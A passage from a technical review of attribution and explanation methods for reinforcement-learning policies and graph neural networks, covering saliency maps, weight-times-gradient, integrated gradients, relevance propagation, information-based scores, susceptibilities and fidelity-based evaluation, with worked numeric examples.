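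In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the total reward, typically because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its usual pattern. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.274. In a third test, they checked the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Saliency had a statistically significant correlation with distance for two of the five enemies, but both correlations were weak and they had opposite signs. Moving the enemies had almost no effect on their saliency.

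These results are stronger evidence against the interpretations than against the maps. If a policy has a habit tied to one part of the screen, a faithful map should change when the bricks move. The Amidar maps also correctly marked the game score as important, since changing it changed the reward. But they couldn't show how the agent used the score or how much a given change would reduce the reward. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and then testing them with experiments. Their advice applies equally to weights, because a high score on an edge doesn't show what the edge does.

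Saliency scores need extra care when an agent's network outputs a value for each action, because this value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. If blurring a region lowers every value by 2, the region gets a high score even though the agent's choice stays the same. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) pointed out this ambiguity in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They compared five perturbation methods on four games, testing whether the maps depend on the agent's learned weights and whether degrading the highlighted regions affects its output.

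More recent work, such as *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), tries to make saliency quantitative. The paper describes earlier uses as mainly exploratory and uses relevance propagation to track how agents' attention develops. It also cites evidence that the attention of some Atari agents gradually came to resemble human gaze, and that this change was associated with better play. A saliency map that resembles human gaze is plausible, but it may not faithfully show what the agent relies on.

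### Gradient scores for single weights

A saliency map covers only the input nodes of a weight graph, but the derivative with respect to a weight gives a score for an edge. The table shows three such scores for the example policy at (1, 1), along with the effect of deleting each edge.

| Edge | Size of weight | Gradient of z | Weight × gradient | Fall in z on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1–h1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
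| h1–z | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| x2–h2 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| h2–z | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The gradient is the change in z per unit change in the weight. Ranking by gradient alone puts x2–h2 first and h2–z joint last, although deleting either one cuts the same chain. Weight times gradient matches the effect of deletion exactly, because z is a linear function of any single weight as long as no ReLU switches on or off. Setting a weight w to zero therefore lowers z by w times the gradient.

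Weight times gradient is also unchanged by the rescaling that alters a ranking by size. In the rescaled policy of the first section, the weight on x1–h1 rises from 2 to 20 and its gradient drops from 0.5 to 0.05, so the product is still 1.0. In general, multiplying a weight by a factor in this way divides its gradient by the same factor, so the weight and the gradient both change but their product does not.

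This method is also faster than deletion, because one backward pass scores every weight, while deletion needs a separate run for each. The scores within a layer of the example policy add up to z (1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5). Adding scores from different layers would count each chain more than once.

Weight times gradient can differ from the effect of deleting an edge when the deletion switches a ReLU on or off. Suppose x2 also fed h1, with a weight of −1.5. At (1, 1), the sum into h1 would be 0.5, and h1 would add 0.25 to z. Weight times gradient would still give x1–h1 a score of 1.0, but deleting that edge would turn h1 off and lower z by only 0.25. If the weight from x2 were −2.5 instead, h1 would already be off and all its edges would score 0, but deleting the x2 edge would turn h1 on and raise z by 1.0.

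Saturation, where a curve becomes nearly flat, also makes weight times gradient differ from the effect of deleting an edge. If the output is the probability of going right, then at x = (4, 4), z is 10 and the probability is 0.99995, so a small change in any weight barely affects it. Weight times gradient gives the edge x2–h2 a score of 0.0003, but deleting the edge lowers the probability by 0.018, about 66 times as much. Tanh units, which flatten at both ends, cause the same problem inside a network.

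### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients reduces the saturation problem by averaging the gradient along a path. Researchers mostly use it on inputs, but it works on weights too. With a baseline of zero, the score of weight wᵢ is

wᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂f(tw)/∂wᵢ dt,

where f is the chosen output and t scales all the weights together from zero up to their trained values. The scores of all weights add up to the difference between the output of the trained network and that of the all-zero network.

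For z at (1, 1), each edge scores 0.5 in the h1 chain and 0.75 in the h2 chain, for a total of 2.5. For the probability of going right, each edge scores 0.085 in the h1 chain and 0.127 in the h2 chain, for a total of 0.424. This total equals the full drop when both chains are missing, while the separate deletions in the first section accounted for only 0.300 of it. Rescaling leaves these scores unchanged, because it doesn't alter the function the network computes at any point on the path.

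Averaging the gradient along the path takes one backward pass per sampled point. The path also runs through networks that nobody trained, such as one with every weight halved, and their gradients affect the result. A different baseline can give different scores, so two people can explain the same weight differently without either making a mistake.

All these scores describe an output in a single state. To score weights by their effect on the return, one could differentiate the expected return with respect to the weights, as many training algorithms do. But this gradient is zero at a peak of the return, so weight times gradient is zero for every weight, even one whose deletion would ruin the policy. This makes the score a poor guide to which weights a well-trained policy needs.

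### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units in the layer below, then divides each unit's share among its own inputs, and continues down to the input layer. The share that unit j passes to unit i is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ,

where xᵢ is the output of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between the two, zⱼ is the sum into unit j and Rⱼ is the relevance of j. A unit's own relevance is the total of the shares it receives. The shares of each unit add up to its relevance if there are no biases, so every layer has the same total. This is LRP's conservation rule.

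In the example policy at (1, 1), the relevance of z is 2.5. Unit h1 receives (0.5 × 2 / 2.5) × 2.5 = 1.0 and h2 receives 1.5, and each passes its whole share to its one input. The share on each edge equals the edge's weight times its gradient. This holds for ReLU networks in general when the propagation uses this basic rule and starts from the output itself.

The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If h1–z had the weight −0.74, the contributions to z would be −1.48 and 1.5, leaving z at 0.02. Starting from the probability, 0.505, the rule would give h1 a relevance of −37.4 and h2 a relevance of 37.9. One remedy is to add a small number ε to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the relevances shrink to −6.2 and 6.3, but they add up to 0.08 instead of 0.505. Adding ε also makes the scores depend on scale again, because ε stays fixed when a rescaling changes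 zⱼ.

Another remedy divides relevance separately among the positive and negative contributions, weighting the two parts by α and β, with α + β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives all 0.505 to h2 and nothing to h1, which hides that h1 had an almost equally large effect in the opposite direction. Each remedy has a drawback, and readers need to know which version produced a given set of scores.

### Relevance in a robot's policy

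The master's thesis *Representation Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms in Robotic Environments* (Taghian Jazi, 2022) applied LRP to GNN policies that controlled simulated robots and took the robot's body as an input graph. Taghian Jazi trained the policies with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that maximizes reward while keeping the choice of actions varied. For each joint, LRP traced relevance from the torque the policy chose back to the parts of the body. The thesis averaged the scores over 20 episodes for each of ten training runs.

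To check the scores, Taghian Jazi trained new policies, each with the readings of one body part hidden. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the torso and back thigh had the highest scores, and hiding their readings hurt performance most. On a walking robot, the torso scored far above every other part, and the agent could not learn the task without its readings. The scores of other parts were less reliable. HalfCheetah's front foot scored higher than its effect on performance justified, and the walker's left leg scored lower.

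A second test blocked the torque at one joint at a time. The walker's two feet had the highest scores, and blocking them reduced performance, as expected. Its left thigh also scored high, but blocking it improved performance. Taghian Jazi concludes that LRP fails for joints that behave unexpectedly or that a good policy doesn't need.

Each test retrained the policy, so the tests can't settle whether LRP was at fault. They show whether the task requires a part, while LRP is supposed to show what a particular policy relies on. The original policy may have depended heavily on the left thigh even though another policy can do better without it. The new policies were also ordinary fully connected networks, which Taghian Jazi chose so that the results wouldn't depend on the architecture, but this made them even less like the policies that LRP explained. For these reasons, the successes are also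 only weak evidence that LRP's explanations are faithful.

How the thesis combines scores may have contributed to the failure. It puts the relevances of each joint on a common scale and averages them over the body parts. A joint can therefore get a high score because its relevance is spread evenly over the body, even if its torque matters little. Relevances with opposite signs at different moments can also cancel when averaged over time.

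The thesis scores parts of the robot but not weights. The backward pass already computes a share for every connection, so scoring the weights would take little extra computation. A GNN policy uses each weight for many edges of the input graph, so a weight's score would have to be a sum over all of those edges.

### Mutual information between a unit and the action

Information-theoretic scores measure how much a unit's activity reveals about the action. For a unit U and an action A, the mutual information is

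I(U; A) = Σ p(u, a) log₂ [p(u, a) / (p(u) p(a))],

where the sum covers all combinations of activity and action. GNNExplainer starts from the same quantity but applies it to a subgraph and a prediction. Here the probabilities come from recording the unit and the action over many states. With two equally common actions, the score runs from 0 bits for a unit that reveals nothing to 1 bit for a unit that reveals the action completely.

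Scoring units one at a time can miss what they do together. Suppose a policy reads two independent fair bits and goes right when exactly one of them is 1, a rule called exclusive-or. Knowing either bit alone leaves left and right equally likely, so each bit carries 0 bits of information about the action. The two together determine the action, so the pair carries 1 bit. Ranking single inputs by this information would put both at the bottom, although fixing either one at 0 changes the action in half of all cases.

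The scores also depend on how the network encodes the rule. If it computes exclusive-or with two hidden units, one active only for (1, 0) and the other only for (0, 1), each unit carries 0.31 bits of information about the action. Both scores are above zero, but they don't show that the two units jointly determine the action.

Mutual information also doesn't distinguish causes from correlates, so unlike deletion, it doesn't show what the policy depends on. A hidden unit that copies x1 may have high mutual information with the action even if all its outgoing weights are zero and deleting it would change nothing. Conversely, a unit that never varies scores zero even if the policy depends on it. If x1 equals 1 in every state the agent meets, h1 always outputs 2 and carries 0 bits, yet deleting it lowers z by 1.0.

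These scores also belong to units, which is a problem for a weight graph. The message along an edge is the unit's output times a fixed weight, and multiplying by a nonzero constant neither adds nor removes information. Rescaling therefore leaves the true mutual information unchanged, and every outgoing edge of a unit gets the same score, however large its weight.

### Estimating information from continuous activations

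The formula requires probabilities, but a unit's output is usually a continuous number that rarely takes the same value twice. A common solution is to sort the outputs into bins and count how often each bin occurs with each action. The choice of bins can decide the result. The estimate is always zero with a single bin. If the bins are so narrow that each contains one recorded state, every bin goes with exactly one action, and a unit that outputs pure noise appears to determine the action completely.

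Using a moderate number of bins reduces this error but doesn't remove it. For a unit unrelated to the action, the estimate is too high by about (b − 1)(k − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, where b is the number of bins, k the number of actions and N the number of independent states. With 100 bins, two actions and 1,000 states, that is 0.07 bits. Consecutive states in an episode resemble each other, so 1,000 recorded steps contain fewer than 1,000 independent states, and the error is larger. Scoring pairs of units to catch cases like exclusive-or increases the error further, because 100 bins per unit become 10,000 bins per pair.

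The mutual information between a continuous activation and a continuous action, such as a torque, is infinite if the action is a deterministic, non-constant function of the activation. Any finite estimate then depends on the bins or noise that the researcher added.

### Information-bottleneck attribution

Information-bottleneck attribution makes added noise part of the method. It replaces the output h of each unit in a layer with

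h̃ = λh + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is random noise with the same mean and spread as the unit's usual output. At λ = 1 the unit works normally, and at λ = 0 only noise gets through. An optimizer chooses a λ for every unit so that the policy still favors its original action while as little information as possible passes. The score of a unit is the information it still has to transmit. In the usual version, with Gaussian noise, this is

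−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²d² − 1] nats,

where d is the distance of h from its mean in standard deviations. For a unit one standard deviation from its mean, the score is 0.44 nats at λ = 0.5 and 2.21 at λ = 0.9.

This method can handle exclusive-or because the optimizer adjusts all units together. Noise in either bit makes the action unpredictable, so both bits have to get through. The method is much like a graph explainer in that λ acts as a soft mask and a penalty controls how much gets through. The main difference is that a closed gate replaces a unit's value with typical values of that unit, while a masked edge supplies zero. A unit that never varies therefore scores zero here as well, because replacing its value with a typical one changes nothing.

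### Susceptibilities

In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) address the vanishing gradient of the return differently, by studying how the return changes near the trained weights. They measure performance by regret, the best achievable return minus the policy's own. They use a noisy form of gradient descent to sample many sets of weights near the trained ones, drawing sets with low regret more often.

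The researchers then calculate how this collection would respond if the agent started more often in a chosen state s. For a component C of the network, such as a layer, the susceptibility is

χ_C(s) = −Cov[δ_C(w)(G(w) − G(w*)), G_s(w) − G(w)].

Here w* is the trained set of weights, G(w) is the regret with weights w, and G_s(w) is the regret when every episode starts in s. The factor δ_C limits the first term to changes in C's own weights. The value is positive if starting more often in s increases the effective complexity of C, and negative if it decreases it. Effective complexity roughly measures how precisely C's weights must be set to keep the regret low. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed the technique for language models in *Structural Inference*, where the perturbation shifts the text data, for instance toward legal documents.

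Elliott and colleagues tested it on an agent that moves a mouse toward cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In 40% of the training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Over three phases of training, the agent first moved up or left at random and ignored the cheese, then headed for the top-left corner, and finally went straight to the cheese.

They scored six components: three convolutional blocks that process the image of the grid, two fully connected layers and the layer that outputs the action. In the first phase, the convolutional blocks accounted for only 1.2% of the variation in the scores. This is a useful check, because a policy that ignores the image can't depend on the layers that process it. In the second phase, when the agent had to use the image, the convolutional blocks dominated.

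During the third phase, the policy's behaviour stayed almost the same, but the spread of the susceptibilities shrank by a factor of about seven on average. Early in this phase, the network seemed to handle some directions differently from others, even when training treated all directions equally. Of the 101 runs trained that way, 79% had one or two special directions, which varied from run to run.

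One experiment tested whether the special directions were real by pushing the network's activations toward those it would have if the cheese were on the opposite side of the mouse, and measuring how hard a push it took to stop the agent moving toward the cheese. In the second fully connected layer, the special directions required a harder push in 76% of 79 runs, but in the first convolutional block they required a slightly weaker one. Another experiment removed a small group of starting states that stood out in the susceptibilities during the first phase. The share of runs that reached the third phase fell from 91% to 67%, while removing a mirrored group left it at 89%, so the states that stood out did matter for later learning.

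The measures agree only partly. By the end of training, the susceptibilities singled out directions in only 2 of 97 runs, but the differences in resistance persisted. In a related set of runs, two directions resisted more whether or not the susceptibilities had singled them out. Most of these checks also concern starting states rather than components, so the ranking of layers has much less support than the grouping of states.

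The method is still far from scoring individual edges. It needs many samples of the weights and an estimate of the regret for each sample, which in most environments means running the policy repeatedly. Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly in their small grid world. Their theory also assumes that optimal policies follow optimal trajectories with certainty, which excludes most environments with random outcomes.

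### The families compared

The table compares these methods with the two main graph explainers. The last column refers to the ReLU rescaling from the earlier sections.

| Method | Object scored | Cost per case | Data needed beyond the case | Dependence on states | Effect of rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | inputs | one backward pass | none | one score per state | none |
| Perturbation map | input regions | one run per region | none | one score per state | none |
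| Size of weight | weights | almost none | none | none | changes the score |
| Gradient alone | weights | one backward pass | none | one score per state | changes the score |
| Weight × gradient | weights | one backward pass | none | one score per state | none |
| Relevance propagation | inputs, units or edges | one backward pass | none | one score per state | none for the basic rule; some with ε |
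| Integrated gradients | inputs or weights | one backward pass per point on the path | a baseline | one score per state | none with a zero baseline |
| Unit–action mutual information | units | counting over all recorded states | many states and actions | one score for all states | none in theory; fixed bins can change it |
| Information-bottleneck attribution | units | one optimization | typical activations of each unit | one score per state | none if the noise scales with the unit |
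| Susceptibilities | components, paired with starting states | many weight samples, each with a regret estimate | access to the environment | one score per starting state | possible, since sampling stays near the trained weights |
| GNNExplainer | edges, optionally nodes | 100 to 300 rounds of optimization | none | one mask per state if the policy is the predictor | none if the policy is the predictor; possible with a separate GNN |
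| PGExplainer | edges | one pass after training | many training cases | only if the node features vary with the state | possible |

Weight times gradient is hard to improve on as a quick score of every weight in one state. It needs no training, and its failures are predictable enough to check by deleting the top-ranked edges. A learned graph explainer is worth the extra work only if it captures joint effects or predicts something that a gradient can't, such as the gain from a future weight update.

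No published study appears to compare these families on the weights of a policy. REVEAL-IT compares itself only with other graph explainers, so its results don't show whether it beats weight times gradient. Huber and colleagues compare perturbation methods with one another. Taghian Jazi states that no earlier method was available for comparison, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how susceptibilities relate to other interpretability tools.

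The closest available comparison is on the edges of input graphs, outside reinforcement learning. *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki, 2021) tested GNNExplainer against gradient saliency, the related gradient method Grad-CAM, removal of one edge at a time, and LIME. LIME weakens random groups of edges, records the outputs, fits a linear regression and uses its coefficients as the scores.

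The ranking depended on the task. On artificial graphs with planted "houses", saliency found 91% of the correct edges, compared with 87% for GNNExplainer and 67% for LIME. On molecules, where the correct edges formed a benzene ring, LIME found 99% and saliency 62%. GNNExplainer found only 44%, not far above the 36% for random scores. Its strong results on planted patterns didn't carry over to real molecules, so they may not carry over to policies either.

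In a third test, Kasanishi and colleagues deleted the five top-ranked edges in order and measured the fall in the output. On a scientific citation network, one-at-a-time removal scored 2.14 and LIME 2.13, ahead of saliency at 1.78 and GNNExplainer at 0.57. LIME took 0.98 seconds per case and removal took 3.63. On the slowest of the three datasets, they took 79 and 705 seconds. Because the test itself removes edges, it favors methods that rank edges by removing them.

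## Removal tests and what they assume

A removal test removes either the edges that an explainer marked as important or all the other edges, then measures how much the model's output changes. Most evaluations of graph explainers use removal tests because they don't require a known correct explanation. The tests assume that the output is still meaningful when part of the graph is missing, and several research groups have tried to fix them for cases where it isn't.

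### Necessity and sufficiency

Let f(G) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen label or action on the full graph G, and let S be the explanation subgraph. The standard measures are:

- Positive fidelity: Fid+ = f(G) − f(G without S). A high value means that the output needs the explanation.
- Negative fidelity: Fid− = f(G) − f(S). A value near zero means that the explanation is sufficient on its own.
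- Fidelity difference: Fid+ − Fid−, which rewards explanations that are both necessary and sufficient.
- Unfaithfulness: 1 − exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence between the outputs on G and on S. It is zero when the outputs match and approaches 1 as they move apart. Like Fid−, it tests sufficiency.

Evaluators average these values over many cases, but the table covers only one, the example policy at x = (1, 1). The explanation can include x1–h1 and x2–h2, and the two edges into z always stay in place.

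| Explanation | Probability of "right" without it | Probability with only it | Fid+ | Fid− | Difference (before rounding) | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2–h2 | 0.731 | 0.818 | 0.193 | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.046 |
| x1–h1 | 0.818 | 0.731 | 0.107 | 0.193 | −0.087 | 0.114 |
| both | 0.500 | 0.924 | 0.424 | 0 | 0.424 | 0 |

All four measures prefer x2–h2 to x1–h1. The two fidelities swap between these explanations because removing one edge leaves exactly the other.

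Keeping both edges gets the best score on every measure but explains nothing. In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) note that the whole graph always does trivially well, even on their improved measures. Fidelity scores are therefore comparable only between explanations of the same size.

Fid+ can also be negative. In the earlier variant where h1–z has the weight −0.5, deleting x1–h1 raises the probability of going right, so Fid+ is −0.195. When Fid+ is averaged over many states, positive and negative values can cancel and make an influential edge look irrelevant. Unfaithfulness can't cancel this way because KL is never negative.

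Some evaluators count changed decisions instead. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines the probability of sufficiency as the share of graphs whose prediction stays the same when only the explanation remains, and the probability of necessity as the share whose prediction changes without it. At (1, 1), either edge alone keeps the agent going right, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary.

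The names of the measures vary too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses "Fidelity+" for adding features back to an empty input, most important first, and "Fidelity−" for removing edges one after another. Readers comparing scores from two papers have to check which procedure each used.

Computing Fid+ for a soft mask requires the mask's complement. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives an edge with mask value m the value 1 − m in the graph that represents removal, so the size penalty can affect the score. At (1, 1), the earlier soft masks gave x2–h2 a value of 1 at both penalties, while x1–h1 got 0.04 at L = 0.1 and 0.74 at L = 0.02. Fid+ is 0.201 at L = 0.1 and 0.360 at L = 0.02, even though both masks rank the edges identically. A mask of 0.5 on every edge is its own complement, so its fidelity difference is zero for any model.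 Converting the mask to a fixed number of kept edges avoids both problems but requires choosing that number.

### Graphs the model has never seen

Fidelity scores, like learned masks, become unreliable when a fragment of a graph is unlike the GNN's training data. Zheng and colleagues give the example of MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations. The accepted explanation for a mutagenic molecule is a nitro group, which has only two edges. To compute Fid−, the evaluator runs the model on those two edges alone. If the predicted probability drops, the nitro group may be insufficient for the prediction, or the model may be misclassifying a fragment unlike its training data. Fid+ has the same weakness when the explanation is large, because removing it leaves little of the graph.

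On a weight graph, the problem arises even when the policy itself is the predictor, because deleting an edge may give the policy's units values they never received in training. If x1 is 1 in every state the agent meets, h1 always outputs 2. Deleting x1–h1 makes h1 output 0, which lowers the probability by 0.107, but the agent never faces that situation.

### Robust fidelity

Zheng and colleagues proposed removing fewer edges at a time. Their version of Fid+ deletes each explanation edge with probability α₁ and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Their version of Fid− keeps the whole explanation and retains each of the remaining edges with probability α₂. Both measures average the change in output over many random draws. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the original measures. Setting α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1 removes nothing, which avoids unfamiliar graphs but makes every score zero. In the experiments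 α₁ was 0.1 and α₂ was 0.9, so each draw removed about a tenth of the explanation for Fid+ and about a tenth of the other edges for Fid−.

On the example policy, the robust scores are a tenth of the original ones. For x2–h2, Fid+ becomes 0.019 and Fid− becomes 0.011. The ranking stays the same because each part contains only one edge.

Zheng and colleagues tested the measures on four datasets where the patterns that determine the labels are known. They made worse explanations from these patterns by dropping some correct edges and adding some wrong ones, up to 90% of each. They then compared each measure with the edit distance, the number of changes that separate an explanation from the correct pattern. Fid+ should fall as this distance grows, so its ideal rank correlation with the distance is −1.

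The original Fid+ often failed. For GCN, a type of GNN that scales messages by the number of neighbors, its correlations were 0.229, 0.095, −0.924 and −0.190 on the four datasets. For GIN, which adds messages without scaling them, they ranged from −1.000 to 1.000. Robust Fid+ scored −0.990 or −1.000 in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. In the eighth, GIN on trees with planted grids, it scored 1.000, which is a perfectly reversed ranking. All the other fidelity measures also failed there. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalizes poorly on this task. Another possible reason is that this GIN didn't rely on the grids, in which case the supposedly correct explanations were wrong for this model.

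### F-Fidelity

Removing a tenth of a large explanation can still remove a lot, and some models react badly even to small changes. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, a follow-up from an overlapping team, therefore train the model to cope with missing inputs before they test the explanations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on inputs from which a random share, up to β, is missing. No explainer has any influence on what goes missing.
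2. Get the explanation of each test case, with s elements out of a total of n.
3. Remove a random share of the explanation for Fid+, or of the remainder for Fid−, but never more than βn elements. For Fid+, the share is α = min(α₀, βn/s), where α₀ is the share the evaluator originally chose.
4. Run the fine-tuned copy on the result and average the loss of accuracy over many draws.

With 1,000 elements, β = 0.1, α₀ = 0.5 and an explanation of 400 elements, robust fidelity would remove 200 elements. The cap reduces this to 100, which is within the range the copy was trained on.

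An older method, ROAR, also retrains the model, but after removing the input features that a particular explainer ranks highest. This requires a new model for every explainer. It also leaks information, because the shape of the removed region can reveal the class, as when the retrained model recognizes a cat from a cat-shaped hole.

Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity on images, time series and text. They added increasing amounts of noise to explanations from established methods, so that the order of quality was known. They then checked whether each measure recovered this order at explanation sizes from 5% to 95% of the input. The table gives the rank correlations over all sizes on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, for the test that removes important pixels. A perfect score is −1.

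| Source of the explanations | Plain fidelity | ROAR | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad Squared (averaged squared gradients) | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |

On Grad-CAM explanations, plain fidelity and ROAR ranked the noisier versions higher. F-Fidelity generally ranked them lower, as it should, but still made mistakes. Its advantage depended on the type of data. On sensor readings from a boiler, in the test that keeps the important part, F-Fidelity reached a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.22 for plain fidelity, where 1 is perfect. On text, plain fidelity worked about as well as the newer measures because the models could already handle missing words. Zheng and colleagues suggest masking random parts of the input first and using F-Fidelity if the model's accuracy drops.

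These experiments assume that adding noise always makes an explanation worse. That is reasonable if the original explanation was good, but adding noise to a poor explanation may not make it worse. The imperfect result on Grad-CAM could therefore reflect a weakness in the explanations as well as in the measure.

F-Fidelity may also help choose the size of an explanation, which the penalty L otherwise sets. Zheng and colleagues prove that, as the explanation grows, the F-Fidelity version of Fid+ rises until the explanation includes the whole group of most influential elements, and eventually falls. The peak would then indicate the right size. The proof assumes that elements fall into clear tiers of influence and that the explainer ranks them correctly, but nobody can check the second assumption in advance.

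F-Fidelity is hard to apply to a policy's own weights because fine-tuning changes them. The test would then measure what the fine-tuned copy depends on, and that copy may have learned to rely on more weights than the original does. The method is better suited to a separate GNN that takes weight graphs as input, since an evaluator can fine-tune that GNN on randomly masked policies without changing the policies. The evaluator still has to check that the fine-tuned GNN uses the same evidence as the original GNN.

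### What removing an edge means

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "removing an edge". Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on it, such as the number of neighbors. Message suppression leaves the edge in place and sets its message to zero.

Suppose a node averages three incoming messages, 3, 6 and 9, to get 6. If structural deletion removes the edges that carry 3 and 6, only one neighbor is left and the average rises to 9. If message suppression sets those two messages to zero instead, the node still divides by three and the average falls to 3. In a team of robots, deletion corresponds to a robot knowing that a teammate has left, and suppression corresponds to a teammate going silent while the robot still counts it.

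Di Mauro and colleagues prove that zeroing an edge's message and deleting the edge give the same output if every layer meets two conditions and the final output depends only on the node states. First, adding a zero message must not affect the aggregate, which holds for a sum but not for an average. Second, the factor applied to each message must not depend on which other edges exist. GIN meets both conditions. GCN fails the second because it scales messages by the number of neighbors, and GATv2 fails it because its attention weights always add up to 1. If the first layer sums its messages, the two changes differ there only because deletion recomputes the factors on the remaining messages.

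An explainer also has to use one of these kinds of removal to compute its scores. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients to build two edge rankings, one based on each kind, and evaluated each ranking under both. They removed up to half of the edges, most important first, and measured the area under the curve of the change in output. The experiment covered nine datasets, with 40 trained models for each combination of dataset and architecture.

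On all nine GIN combinations, the two kinds of removal gave logits within 0.00001 of each other, consistent with the proof. In 10 of the 11 GCN and GATv2 combinations, the relative scores of the two rankings depended on the kind of removal. In nine, each ranking scored higher under the kind of removal used to build it. An evaluator can thus favor an explainer by choosing the kind of removal that explainer uses.

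The result also depends on the unit of removal. GNNs treat an undirected edge as two directed edges, which a ranking can score separately or together. Scoring them together raised the number of combinations from nine to 11. Measuring the probability instead of the logit also changed the result on some datasets.

GNNExplainer's results were less consistent. A fixed GNNExplainer ranking scored differently under the two kinds of removal in seven of 11 combinations, but when masks were built for each kind, each mask outscored the other under its own kind in only four. Repeated runs on the same graph often produced only weakly correlated rankings, and even 1,600 rounds of optimization, far more than the usual 100 to 300, didn't stabilize them. A single run is therefore weak evidence about which edges matter, whichever removal test follows.

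Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting the kind of removal, the measured output and the unit, and trying both kinds of removal when the question doesn't determine which to use. They don't claim that either kind is correct, or that a larger change means a better explanation.

The example policy meets both conditions because its units add their inputs and its weights are fixed. Setting a weight to zero is therefore the same as deleting the edge. A separate GNN that reads the policy's weight graph adds a third option, which is to set the weight to zero in the GNN's input. This leaves an edge with the feature 0, which may still carry a message and still makes its two nodes neighbors. The GNN can therefore treat a zero weight and a missing edge differently, although the policy is the same in both cases.

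### Bounds and local approximations

Earlier work tried to limit how unfaithful an explanation can be without relying on a single removal. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, make small random changes to a node's features and edges, and compare the model's predictions with and without the explanation's mask. They define unfaithfulness as the average distance between these predictions over a set K that contains the node and its altered versions. They prove that

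unfaithfulness ≤ γ × (1 + |K|)/|K| × ‖Δ‖,

where Δ is the change in the node's embedding when the mask drops the unimportant parts, and γ limits how strongly the rest of the network can amplify that change. The example policy shows the idea. The slope of the logistic function is never more than 0.25. Dropping x1–h1 changes z by 1.0, so the probability can change by at most 0.25, and it actually changes by 0.107.

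No explainer violated the bound in the experiments. On a graph of credit applicants, ranking nine methods by the bound gave a similar order to ranking them by their measured scores, with a rank correlation of 0.72. A low bound guarantees that the prediction changes little, but an explanation with a high bound may still be good.

More troublingly, randomly chosen edges had the lowest unfaithfulness on most datasets and were hard to beat on the rest. Random edges scored 0.020 and GNNExplainer 0.021 on a graph of credit card users, and 0.431 and 0.430 on a graph of scientific papers. Either the explainers were no better than chance or the test didn't separate good explanations from bad ones. Later work by Zheng and colleagues makes the second more credible, since they found that plain fidelity sometimes rates completely random explanations above ones that match the known answer.

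Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, treat an explanation as a small model p that predicts how the output F will change when the graph changes slightly. Its unfaithfulness is the average squared error of these predictions:

Δ(p) = E[((p(G) − p(G′)) − (F(G) − F(G′)))²],

where G′ is a randomly altered copy of G. Gradient scores correspond to a linear p, which assumes that the effects of separate edges add up. Wang and colleagues prove that this can't hold in general for a graph convolutional network with more than one layer, because information that travels along two edges depends on the product of their strengths.

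The chains of the example policy behave the same way. At (1, 1), halving both x2–h2 and h2–z cuts their contribution to z from 1.5 to 0.375, a fall of 1.125. The gradients predict a fall of 0.75 for each edge, or 1.5 in total.

Wang and colleagues proposed KEC, a non-linear p with a separate term for each path length, up to the number of layers in the GNN. The table gives KEC's unfaithfulness on Cora, a citation network of scientific papers, when they changed edge strengths by up to 0.5 and when they made all-or-nothing changes to edges with probability 0.5.

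| Method | Changed edge strengths | All-or-nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| KEC | 0.0004 | 0.06 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.0007 | 0.38 |
| Best linear fit | 0.0023 | 0.45 |
| GNNExplainer, soft mask | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| GNNExplainer, hard mask | 3.81 | 0.53 |
| PGExplainer | 1.35 | 0.75 |

KEC beat the subgraph methods by a wide margin, but plain saliency came close to it when the changes were gradual. On artificial graphs with planted house-shaped subgraphs, a linear fit matched KEC on gradual changes and beat it on all-or-nothing changes (0.33 compared with 0.50). The tests favored KEC because its parameters minimize the error they measure, whereas GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph that preserves one prediction.

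These results therefore show that an explanation can preserve a prediction and still be a poor guide to what happens when the graph changes, but not that KEC is better at finding the important edges. Newer studies support treating preserved predictions and the effects of graph changes as separate questions. Di Mauro and colleagues cite work by Azzolin and colleagues from 2025, which found that faithfulness measures aren't interchangeable, and from 2026, which constructed explanations that score well without explaining the model.

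### Redundant edges

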